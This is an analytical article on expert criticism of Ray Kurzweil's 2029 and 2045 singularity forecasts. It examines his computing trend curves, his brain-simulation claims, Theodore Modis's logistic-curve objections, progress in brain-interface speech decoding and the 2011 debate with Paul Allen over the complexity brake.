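# Expert criticism of Ray Kurzweil's singularity timelines and brain-simulation claims

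## What Kurzweil predicts and how he argues for it

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who predicts that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that people will have merged with far more powerful machines by 2045. He calls this merger the Singularity. His technical field is pattern recognition, and he led the development of the first software that could read printed text in any typeface. Science News describes him as a director of engineering at Google and a co-founder of Singularity University. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to connect brains to computers without surgery.

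Unlike most writers on the far future, Kurzweil gives years for his predictions, which is the main reason scientists have argued with him for so long. They disagree about how fast computing improves, how much anyone understands about the brain, and how much a human-level machine would change.

### The dated claims

Kurzweil's 2029 date goes back to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He explained his reasoning at length in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which included a schedule of how much computing power a fixed sum would buy. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gave 2045 as the date of the Singularity and linked 2029 to the Turing test, in which a judge converses in text with a person and a machine and must say which is which. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kurzweil called that test the key step on the way to 2045.

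The Romanian news agency Mediafax notes that his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both years. Around its publication, he told the radio programme Science Friday that machines would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, but that he saw no reason to change the forecast. He also said he was sticking with 2045.

Kurzweil repeated his predictions in 2026. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* summarises a podcast from early that year in which he said that systems in 2026 would resemble human-level AI without convincing people, and that human-level AI was possible in 2027 or 2028. At a San Francisco conference in April, he said it would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, according to the Korean journalist 이 (2026) in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*. He added that by the early 2030s people would find it hard to tell whether a thought came from their brain or from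 an AI joined to it. In remarks from November, included in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he defended merging with machines as part of what humans are, but gave no dates.

Kurzweil has kept the same years but changed the event he predicts for 2029. In the 2005 book, it was a machine passing the Turing test; in 2026, it was "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for a machine that can do the intellectual work people can do. A machine could carry on a conversation and still fail at much of that work. Kurzweil conceded at the April conference that the definition of AGI may be vague, and forecasters define the term differently.

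Kurzweil bases his dates on a three-step argument. First, computing becomes cheap enough to match the brain's raw power. Then the study of the brain supplies the software. Finally, human-level machines improve quickly, and people merge with them.

### Step one: computing power per dollar

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. On a logarithmic graph, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, exponential growth appears as a straight line.

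Kurzweil illustrates this with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through the board, the emperor owes about four billion grains, the yield of one large field. By the last square, he owes 18 million trillion. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that computers had gone through just over 32 doublings since the Second World War, which put them at the start of the second half of the board.

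Kurzweil tracks the price-performance of computing, which is the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys. He plotted the speed per 1,000 constant dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. In his data, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001, so the growth rate was itself increasing.

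He explains the pattern with what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his idea that technologies, especially information technologies, improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), he wrote that engineers drew the first computers on paper and that later engineers designed computers on computers. No single technology can improve exponentially forever. Each follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped path that looks exponential at first and then levels off. Kurzweil accepts this, and in 2001 he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he claims that a new technology takes over each time, as relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits did in turn, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to continued exponential growth. He expected three-dimensional circuits to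 come next.

The essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W accumulates at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these two assumptions give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W grows exponentially. He then lets total spending on computers, N, grow exponentially, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The growth rate of W then rises with N, producing a "double exponential". The argument depends heavily on the first two assumptions. If each advance in knowledge made the next one harder, W would no longer accumulate in proportion to V and the exponential would not follow.

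To get dates, Kurzweil estimates how much computing power a machine would need to match the brain. Neurons are nerve cells that pass on electrical signals, and they influence one another through junctions called synapses. He assumes that most of the brain's computing happens at the synapses. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶, or 20 million billion, calculations per second.

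The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century machines gives, for each 1,000 dollars,

calculations per second = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

and it crosses 2 × 10¹⁶ in about 2023. That is the year he expected 1,000 dollars to buy the capacity of one human brain, although elsewhere in the same essay he has personal computers getting there "around 2020". By 2030 the same money was to buy about a thousand brains' worth, and by 2049 the capacity of ten billion brains, his round number for the human race. His figures from 2000 onward count the simple calculations that neural networks perform (these are programs loosely modelled on connected neurons, which learn from examples). He priced such calculations at a hundredth of ordinary ones or less, an allowance worth about six years of progress at the rate of 2001.

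Kurzweil called his brain estimate conservatively high and said that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move the dates by only a few years. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. With a doubling every year, a target ten times higher takes a little over three extra years to reach, and one a thousand times higher takes ten. But some people thought the error could be much bigger. In his 1993 paper on the Singularity, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence where a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. If so, the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude, or 33 doublings, short.

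The later dates are also more sensitive than the early ones to the assumption that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil's formula implies a doubling time of about 1.2 years in 2000 and about eight months in 2049. If it stayed at 1.2 years, the date for one brain would slip from 2023 to about 2028, and the date for the whole human race from 2049 to about 2068. In 2001 he stressed that his graph curved upward, but when he talked to Science Friday about the 2024 book, he described an "absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" running for 81 years. A straight line on that kind of graph still means exponential growth, but with a constant doubling time instead of a shrinking one.

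### Step two: the software

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil says fast hardware is necessary but not sufficient, since a machine also needs what he calls the software of intelligence. He argues that the best place to find it is the brain.

People use several words for copying a brain, and the differences matter in almost every dispute with him:

- *Reverse-engineering* the brain means working out its principles of operation well enough to build a machine on them, without copying any particular brain.
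- A brain *simulation* is a computer model that reproduces some of a brain's outputs or activity, whether or not its inner workings match.
- *Whole brain emulation* is much more demanding. It is a computer model of an entire brain that reproduces its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail.

An emulation would need, among other things, a connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. The scans Kurzweil proposed would also record the concentrations of chemical messengers at every synapse.

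Kurzweil distinguishes reverse-engineering the brain from emulating a specific person, which he called "downloading" in 2001 and considers more controversial. His forecast for 2029 needs only reverse-engineering. He thinks this is easier because the same circuit patterns recur within a brain region, so engineers can work out the region's method without recording every connection. He cites the small size of the genome as further evidence that the brain's underlying design is compact.

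Kurzweil's best example in 2001 was Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system. Watts combined studies of neuron types with data on how they connect, and wrote software that located and identified sounds in real time, with many of the properties of human hearing. Kurzweil expected similar models for every region of the brain. He also cited an experiment in San Diego in which researchers connected artificial neurons to living neurons from spiny lobsters. The mixed network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as a fully biological one, and Kurzweil took this as a sign that the mathematical model of those neurons was reasonably accurate.

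Both results were real progress on small pieces. The largest artificial replicas Kurzweil mentions had thousands of neurons. Reaching 100 billion would take about 27 more doublings, and a larger circuit does not necessarily compute the right thing.

Kurzweil expected better scanners to supply the data. Researchers could already slice and image a frozen brain, though far too slowly, and he expected scanning to speed up as gene sequencing had during the Human Genome Project. He thought the most practical method would be to send billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, through the brain's capillaries, which he expected to be possible by around 2030. But he also wrote that reverse-engineering runs slightly behind the availability of scans, so nanobots would come too late to help build the human-level machine he predicted for 2029. That machine would have to rely on slower scanning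 methods or on an approach that did not depend on scans.

He did allow for such an approach. The same essay describes training massively parallel neural networks, in combination with other methods, to understand language, and then having computers read "all of the world's literature". He expected computers to read on their own, with understanding, by the second decade of the century. He found brain scanning the most compelling route, but it was not the only one he offered, so delays in neuroscience would not by themselves invalidate his forecast for 2029. They would do more to weaken his claims about copying and extending individual minds.

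### Step three: from 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil argues that once a machine reaches human-level intelligence, it must soon go well past that level, because electronic circuits run millions of times faster than neurons and machines can copy what they learn. One trained speech recogniser can be copied onto any number of computers, whereas a person who has learned French cannot copy that skill to someone else. Intelligent machines would then help design better ones. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium.

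In his account, people take part in this by merging with the machines. Mediafax quotes him as expecting a millionfold expansion of intelligence by 2045, with nanobots entering the brain through the capillaries. The Singularity is the period when change driven by merged human and machine intelligence becomes too fast for an unenhanced person to follow. Kurzweil says that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and that the Singularity only looks like a break in history when seen from the present.

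Vinge's Singularity is a different event from Kurzweil's. Both men quote the mathematician John von Neumann, who said in the 1950s that technology was approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, and the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. But Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the Singularity was the creation of minds greater than human. He listed four ways it might happen: a superhuman computer, a large network that "wakes up", an intimate link between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

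Kurzweil puts roughly sixteen years between human-level machines and the Singularity, whereas Vinge thought the runaway might take place "in the blink of an eye". Vinge also believed that nobody could see past the event, and he counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. Kurzweil thinks people can say meaningful things about life afterwards and expects civilisation to remain human in an extended sense. Because the two men describe different events, evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. If AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly while people stayed as they are, that would support Vinge's forecast, but half of Kurzweil's would not have happened.

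Recent usage has blurred the word further. In Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, Peter Diamandis, a business partner of Kurzweil's, credits him with predicting the point at which AI surpasses all human intelligence combined and starts to improve itself. That description leaves out the merger. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Silicon Valley's leaders now say the world has already entered a period when AI drives change faster than people can keep up. By that standard the Singularity has come almost twenty years early, though it has not yet come by Kurzweil's.

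### Who disagrees, and about what

Critics tend to challenge the part of Kurzweil's argument they know best. Forecasters and economists question his trend lines. Neuroscientists and biologists say he underestimates how much about the brain remains unknown, and computer scientists doubt that software improves as fast as hardware. Philosophers have a separate worry about merging with machines. Susan Schneider, in a passage that Fortune reprints, warns that someone who undergoes enough enhancement may no longer be the same person. Kurzweil raised much the same problem in 2001, when he imagined replacing his neurons a few at a time and could not clearly distinguish the result from making a copy of himself and destroying the original.

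Some thinkers deny that the project can work at all. Vinge names the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as respected opponents of machine minds. Most of Kurzweil's scientific critics accept that a brain is a physical system and that a machine might one day do what it does, but they object to his predicting when this will happen.

Kurzweil still predicts that human-level machines will arrive in 2029, as he did when the economist John Quiggin reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Quiggin republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. The comparison fits many AI forecasts but not Kurzweil's, because his date was 24 years away in 2005 and is now three years away.

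## Whether charts of accelerating change support a date

Kurzweil has published many graphs besides the computing curve to show that change is speeding up. The most ambitious, "Countdown to Singularity", runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) uses it to argue that biological evolution led directly into technology and that the two form one accelerating process. His critics include the physicist who compiled much of the supporting data, and most of their objections apply to any attempt to predict a date from a curve.

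### How the chart produces a straight line

Each point on the chart is a milestone, such as the first cells, the primates, agriculture, printing or the computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. For example, two billion years separate the origin of life from the first cells with nuclei, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, so the points fall close to a straight line, from old events with long gaps to recent events with short gaps.

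That line is partly a result of arithmetic. The gap between an event a million years ago and the next one on the list cannot be more than a million years, because the next one has already happened. The gap can be much shorter, but only if whoever made the list included another event from soon afterwards.

Suppose someone picks milestones evenly in the logarithm of their age: one from a billion years ago, one from 100 million, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago. The waits are then 900 million years, 90 million, 9 million and finally 90 years. More generally, if each milestone is r times as old as the one before it, a milestone of age T has a wait of (1 − r)T, and

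log(wait) = log(T) + log(1 − r)

This is a straight line with a slope of one, whatever the events were. The spacing does not have to be regular either. If r varies at random between a tenth and a half, the waits vary between 50% and 90% of the age. That range is less than a factor of two, so it would hardly show on a chart covering eight or nine powers of ten.

Fading memory can produce the same spacing. If important events happen at a constant rate of λ a year, and an event of age T has a c/T chance of getting onto a list, the expected number of listed events between ages a and b is the integral of λc/T, which is λc × ln(b/a). This depends only on the ratio of the two ages, so every tenfold range of ages has the same expected number of events. A history without acceleration would then produce Kurzweil's line.

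Nobody has shown that forgetting follows this rule, and some acceleration surely happened, since the Precambrian had nothing like the printing press. But the line on the chart would look much the same without any acceleration, so the chart is weak evidence for a law of accelerating change.

The biologist P. Z. Myers objected to Kurzweil's choice of biological events. In a passage quoted in Other Side Reflections' *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), he points out that the cow lineage has similar taxonomic divisions, so cows were "tracking along with us primates" for most of the chart. Kurzweil's list narrows from mammals to primates to apes to the genus *Homo*, which are the branches humans would care about. A cow's family tree also has its finest divisions near the present. The objection does not apply to the points for writing or the telephone, but it leaves little reason to treat them and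 the biological points as one process.

World of Weird Things' *Ray Kurzweil’s Exponential Mythology* (2009) also criticizes the chart's technological points, asking why they include the personal computer but not spaceflight. But this omission does not obviously help Kurzweil, because adding the Moon landing between the computer and the personal computer would shorten the intervals between events and make recent change look even faster. Adding events in the distant past would disrupt his trend line more.

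### The fifteen lists

Kurzweil anticipated the complaint about selection and says the line does not depend on his own choice of events. He plots fifteen lists of milestones together, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". The lists disagree on details, which makes the line thicker but does not change the trend. He adds that the physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events into 28 clusters, or "canonical milestones", and found the same progression.

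Comparing several lists is a sensible way to remove any one compiler's quirks, but not a bias that all the compilers share. They all looked back from about the same time at the same fossils and written records.

The lists were not independent either. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explains that the data came from two of his articles, for which he had gathered fourteen sets of milestones. One set came without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and he says the other twelve sets heavily influenced both. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only Sagan's calendar covered the whole span with its own dates. Kurzweil then reached fifteen by adding a set from Modis's second article, which was an average of thirteen of the sets Kurzweil already had.

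So there were about twelve reasonably separate lists, most of them covering only part of the period. Modis had disclosed these weaknesses in his own articles, and he faults Kurzweil for not checking the data or estimating the uncertainty. Modis stopped reading Kurzweil's book around page 150, but he was well placed to judge this part of it.

### What happens when the line continues

Kevin Drum, a blogger who agreed with Kurzweil about machine intelligence, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. The worked example above gives a similar result, because if the wait is always 90% of the age, an event from eight days ago should have had a successor yesterday.

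The technology writer Kevin Kelly generalised the point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. A straight line of this kind points to a singularity at time zero, which is the date the chart is drawn. Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin plotting the same graph in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was happening then. He thinks ordinary exponential curves have the same problem. On a linear scale they look almost vertical at the right-hand edge, but after another ten years of data that section looks flat and the curve looks almost vertical at the new edge.

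Kurzweil replied to both men and conceded more than his critics usually acknowledge. He told Drum that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. In Kurzweil (2006), *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and says such graphs are meant only to show that change has accelerated in the past. A forecast needs a linear time axis, with a quantity such as price-performance on the logarithmic one, and some reason to think the technology behind the trend will not reach its limits.

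He also rejected Kelly's reading of the word "singularity". He says his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary an outside observer cannot see past, and does not require anything to be infinite. Exponential growth is smooth throughout, but it can still become transformative when it reaches a high enough level. Only a few thousand scientists noticed when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000. The rise from 10 million to 80 million looked the same on a logarithmic plot but had far larger consequences.

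This is a good answer to Kelly's claim that no point on the curve can be special. It also means that the date cannot be read from the shape of the curve alone. It depends on which level of computing power will transform the world, and Kurzweil chooses that level by comparing computers with brains. In *Singularity missed*, Piekniewski (2024) accepts the rising curve of computing performance but objects to this comparison, made through labels that equate points on the curve with the brains of various animals.

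Kurzweil separately claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade, but this cannot be true of the whole Countdown chart. If the waits between milestones had halved every ten years for the past thousand years, the waits a thousand years ago would have been about 10³⁰ times longer than today's, far longer than the age of the universe. Kurzweil says that the acceleration has itself accelerated, so the ten-year doubling time applies only to the recent past.

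His statement that the twenty-first century will see 20,000 years of progress, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), rests on the same claim. Adding up ten decades, each twice as productive as the last, gives about that number. If the rate doubles continuously rather than in steps, the total is nearer 15,000. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, argues that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally, since Kurzweil expects twenty years of progress to take fourteen years and the next twenty to take seven. If the waits kept halving, they would add up to 28 years and progress would be infinite in 2028. If the rate doubles each decade, however, the next two waits are about four and a half years and three and a half, and progress stays finite. Kurzweil's arithmetic therefore holds up, but his claim can't be checked because nobody has a unit for a "year of progress".

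Modis tested the milestones without a logarithmic time axis by numbering them in order and examining how the wait between them changed. An exponential curve put the next milestone 13.4 years after the internet, which he dates to 1995, while a logistic curve put it 38 years after. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update Modis wrote two decades after his original forecast, reports that the exponential implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. Those waits roughly halve each time, so the infinite series would have ended around 2022.

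That counts against extending the milestone series, although Modis decides what qualifies as a milestone. Someone who counts the smartphone or the spread of neural networks might find one or two milestones. Modis's logistic curve puts the next milestone around 2033, and he thinks it could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He had warned in 2006 that the data were too uncertain for anyone to take either fit very seriously.

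### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

Modis's more general objection is that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Growth follows a logistic curve, on which the rate depends both on how much growth has happened and on how much remains. If X is the quantity, M its ceiling and t₀ the time when it reaches half the ceiling, then

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where α sets the steepness. Long before t₀ this is almost identical to the exponential E(t) = M e^(α(t − t₀)). Let f be the fraction of the ceiling that the logistic has reached, so that f = X/M. Rearranging the formula gives e^(α(t − t₀)) = f/(1 − f), and dividing one curve by the other gives

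X/E = 1 − f

The logistic curve is therefore lower than its matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 5% of the ceiling, it is 5% lower than the exponential. The last column of the table is calculated for a technology that doubles every year in its early phase.

| Share of ceiling reached | Logistic below exponential | Exponential above logistic | Years until half the ceiling |
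|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.0% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| 13% | 13% | 15% | 2.7 |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 |

Price-performance data scatter by far more than 5%, because one computer is often a better bargain than another from the same year. To a forecaster at 5% of the ceiling, growth would still look exponential, and it would take about four more years to visibly depart from that curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, suggests that people can tell an exponential from an S-curve once they differ by 15%, at 13% of the ceiling. That might be true of clean data on a linear scale, but a 15% gap would be invisible on a logarithmic chart spanning many powers of ten.

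Kurzweil prints a correlation coefficient beside his fitted curves as a sign of quality, but Modis says it does not show how well a curve fits the data. The coefficient measures how consistently two sets of numbers rise together, so a steep straight line and a nearly flat one are perfectly correlated even though either would fit the other very poorly.

Early data that cannot rule out a ceiling on growth cannot locate one either, so the mathematics limits Modis as much as Kurzweil. Modis tried to get round this by using Kurzweil's "knee", the point where an exponential seems to take off. He explains that an exponential has no such point, because the knee appears to move when the vertical scale changes. But he supposed that people notice a knee when growth starts to affect society, and he looked for that moment in the histories of world population, American oil production and Moore's law. In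 2006 he placed it between 3% and 28% of the eventual ceiling, and in 2012 between 7% and 13%. He argued that if computing reached its knee in 2045, it could then grow by a factor of less than 100, whereas Kurzweil expected a factor of more than 10²⁶.

This argument is weak because it rests on three cases in which Modis chose the knee by eye. In the 2006 paper, he put the start of the population explosion either around 1950 or in the seventeenth century, which gave him 28% or 8%. His ceilings also depend on how much history he includes. He expected world population to level off at 9 billion when he fitted only the twentieth century. When he fitted everything since the time of Christ, he got 1,750 billion by 2700, which he admits may seem absurd.

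Modis's nearer-term forecasts also went badly. In 2012 he described the internet rush as over for the time being. He said use had reached its ceiling of 72% in the United States and would reach 33% in ten years outside America and Europe. That would have left under 40% of the world online, but the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that counts users, put the share at about two thirds by 2023. Modis also expected transistors per chip to increase at most eightfold before Moore's law levelled off. The latest processor on his chart, Intel's Poulson, had about 3 billion transistors, and Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, about 30 times as many. He was right that growth has ceilings but misjudged where they were, which is the same mistake he warns against with exponentials.

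### Whether one technology takes over from another

Kurzweil's best reply to Modis is his claim that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. He traced the trend in computing back to the machines used in the 1890 American census and counted Moore's law as its fifth paradigm. A forecaster who had fitted a logistic curve to vacuum tubes alone would have predicted a ceiling and missed the next half-century of growth.

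Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, answers that successive S-curves have periods of slow growth between them. In the 2012 paper, he adds that a chain of small S-curves usually sits inside a larger one with its own ceiling. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and then there were no more to find. In his model, individual waves last longest in the middle of the larger curve and get shorter towards its end. Shortening product cycles would then mean that the technology was nearly exhausted, whereas Kurzweil would take them as a sign of acceleration.

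In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann doubts that the chip industry's record carries over to other fields. He notes that Moore's law held partly because manufacturers adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. Biotechnology and neuroscience have no comparable plan. He also questions whether technology in general is accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power before she died in the 1960s, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her life. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen less change. His list of inventions is as selective as Kurzweil's, though the fall in child mortality was measured.

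Sources also disagree about whether Kurzweil chose his technologies selectively. The *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses him of cherry-picking the ones that grew exponentially. But Alignment Forum's *Technological Forecasting* cites Bela Nagy's database, perhaps the most systematic collection of such trends, which contains similar curves for many technologies. The trends are common enough, but it is harder to show that they last. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* finds that few of Kurzweil's kept the same pace for twenty years.

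The evidence from computing since 2001 is mixed. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, analysed 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. These chips became the standard hardware for neural networks. The number of calculations per second that a dollar bought doubled about every two and a half years, or about 64-fold over the period. Kurzweil's 2001 formula implies a doubling roughly every year, or about 26,000-fold over the same period. Newer chips gained perhaps another factor of ten by using less precise arithmetic, which works well for neural networks, but that still leaves a large gap.

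A new kind of chip continued the trend, as Kurzweil expected, and growth remained exponential. But the doubling time got longer, while his theory required it to get shorter.

The computing used to train leading AI models grew much faster than chip price-performance. Epoch estimated in 2024 that this computing had increased four- to fivefold every year since 2010, doubling in six months or less. Price-performance that doubles every two and a half years improves by only about 32% a year, so most of the increase came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Kurzweil's model includes rising expenditure, but he expected it to make computing power per dollar improve faster, and the graphics-chip data show no sign of that. Companies also cannot increase spending severalfold a year for very long, because the size of the economy limits how much they can spend.

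### Nordmann's brain interface, and what happened next

Nordmann gave the example of brain interfaces, devices that convert brain signals into computer commands. In 2002, people could send 2 bits a minute through these devices. By 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts argued that at this rate of progress, brain-to-computer communication would be as fast as speech by 2020.

The phrase "this rate of progress" could mean linear or exponential growth. Conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, which is 6,400 bits a minute at five letters a word and Nordmann's eight bits a letter. If the rate had kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year, it would have reached only about 173 bits a minute in 2020, or four words, whereas if it had kept multiplying by twenty every four years, it would have matched speech around 2013. To match speech in 2020, the rate would have to double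 every 1.9 years, which is close to the usual rate for Moore's law and much slower than the twentyfold growth in four years between the two data points.

Nordmann's objection concerned the users rather than the curves. He wrote that they had to concentrate very hard to send each bit, and that making this easier would require knowing far more about how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain.

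He was right about 2020. In 2021 a team at the University of California, San Francisco reported on a man who had been unable to speak since a brainstem stroke. Electrodes on the surface of his brain let him produce about 15 words a minute from a vocabulary of 50.

Progress was quick after that. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford placed tiny electrodes inside the cortex of a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerves that control movement. She reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the system got about one word in four wrong. Also in 2023, the San Francisco group reported 78 words a minute in a woman paralysed by a brainstem stroke, with a similar error rate but a much smaller vocabulary. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reached 97.5% accuracy with a man who had ALS, though he communicated at only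 about 32 words a minute.

By Nordmann's method of counting, 78 words a minute is about 3,100 bits a minute, which implies that the rate has doubled roughly every 2.7 years since 2006. That figure overstates the progress, because it ignores errors and compares different patients using different methods. Still, patients using the later systems tried to speak instead of spelling out letters by concentrating, and software trained on their attempts decoded the signals the brain was sending to the mouth and throat. This did not require the theory of thoughts that Nordmann believed was missing.

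## The 2011 exchange with Paul Allen on the complexity brake

Kurzweil's curves describe hardware, but his machines also need software that thinks. In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves co-wrote an argument against the Singularity based on this gap. Allen had given $100 million in 2003 to start the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, which catalogues brain cells and publishes its data. Greaves had directed work on knowledge systems at Allen's company Vulcan.

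Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, accept that a singularity may happen one day but think it will be "a very long time coming". They use "singularity" roughly as Vinge did, to mean the point at which machines surpass human abilities, so their argument does not cover people merging with machines. MIT Technology Review published the article and, a week later, Kurzweil's (2011) reply, *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*.

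### The case against 2045

Allen and Greaves argue, as Kurzweil had, that a singularity needs smarter programs, since a faster computer only runs today's programs faster. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, divides the rest of their argument by where the software might come from. Engineers could derive it from a detailed understanding of the brain, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected all of these to take until after 2045.

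Allen and Greaves doubted Kurzweil's timetable mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. They argued that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance makes the next one harder. They also said that breakthroughs do not arrive on schedule. Their examples were long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a synapse after use), the arrangement of the cortex in columns, and neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to rewire itself). Each made neuroscientists rethink things they had considered settled. Kurzweil's timetable required brain science to speed up enormously, and they saw no sign of this.

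They thought duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem, because a scan records structure but not function. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird. Simulating flight takes more than "a complete diagram of bird anatomy", because it also depends on how the parts work together.

As for building AI from scratch, Allen and Greaves called existing programs brittle, meaning that a program could do one job well but failed just outside it. A chess program could not use its skill in another game. A medical program with detailed knowledge of the human body could not deduce that a tightrope walker must have good balance. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Allen said much the same of Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Allen and Greaves thought AI researchers were working in the wrong order,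 building programs with narrow expertise and hoping to combine them, whereas children learn about the world in general and then specialise.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil complained that Allen and Greaves had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, since they cited only his 2001 essay. He said he had written the book to answer critics who thought software was "stuck in the mud" or the brain was too complicated.

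Kurzweil then defended the law of accelerating returns against the charge that it is not a physical law. He argued that individual technology projects are unpredictable but the overall trend in price-performance is smooth. He compared this to a gas, whose overall behaviour can be predicted very precisely from the laws of thermodynamics even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He answered the remark that such "laws" work until they don't by repeating that a trend can outlast any one technology, and added that researchers look harder for a replacement as a limit approaches.

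The gas comparison explains less than Kurzweil wanted. If many independent projects contribute to a total, its relative scatter shrinks with the square root of their number, so the total from 10,000 projects varies a hundredth as much, relative to its size, as the output of one. That explains why a curve is smooth, but not which way it goes. An insurer can predict next year's car accidents quite accurately without knowing whether there will be more or fewer in thirty years. The averaging also needs large numbers, so it suits chip-making, where thousands of small improvements add up, better than a science that depends on a few major discoveries.

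Kurzweil denied that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. He said the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, contains about a billion copies of a pattern-recognising mechanism, and that the genome is too small to specify each circuit separately. He also said Allen and Greaves had misread his plan, which was to reverse-engineer the brain's methods, not to simulate a whole brain without understanding it.

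Kurzweil cited Watson as evidence that software was improving. He had some reason to reject the idea that Watson was narrow, since *Jeopardy!* covers almost any subject and Watson had drawn on about 200 million pages of text. *AI systems will prove useful long before they become self aware* (2014) quotes him admitting that Watson understood language less well than people do. He thought it won because computers have fast and reliable memories.

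Other parts of Watson's record better support Allen and Greaves's argument. During the match it won, Watson answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. IBM later tried to adapt the system to advise on cancer treatment, and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas dropped its version after spending about $62 million.

*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reprints long passages from both men, accuses Kurzweil of assuming that people will solve all future problems because they solved past ones. This is too harsh on his account of computing, where he had a century of data, but fairer as a criticism of his claims about the brain, for which he had nothing comparable.

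Allen and Greaves had no data on the rate of progress either. AI Impacts concluded that their article gave too little support for anyone to judge its central claim. Even if progress is slow and much work remains, nobody can say that a field will miss a particular date without some measure of both the rate of progress and the work remaining. In a 2009 Econlib post, the author had made a similar demand of the other side, offering to bet against engineers who would set milestones for reverse-engineering the brain. Without milestones, people could fail for a thousand years and still say that success was possible.

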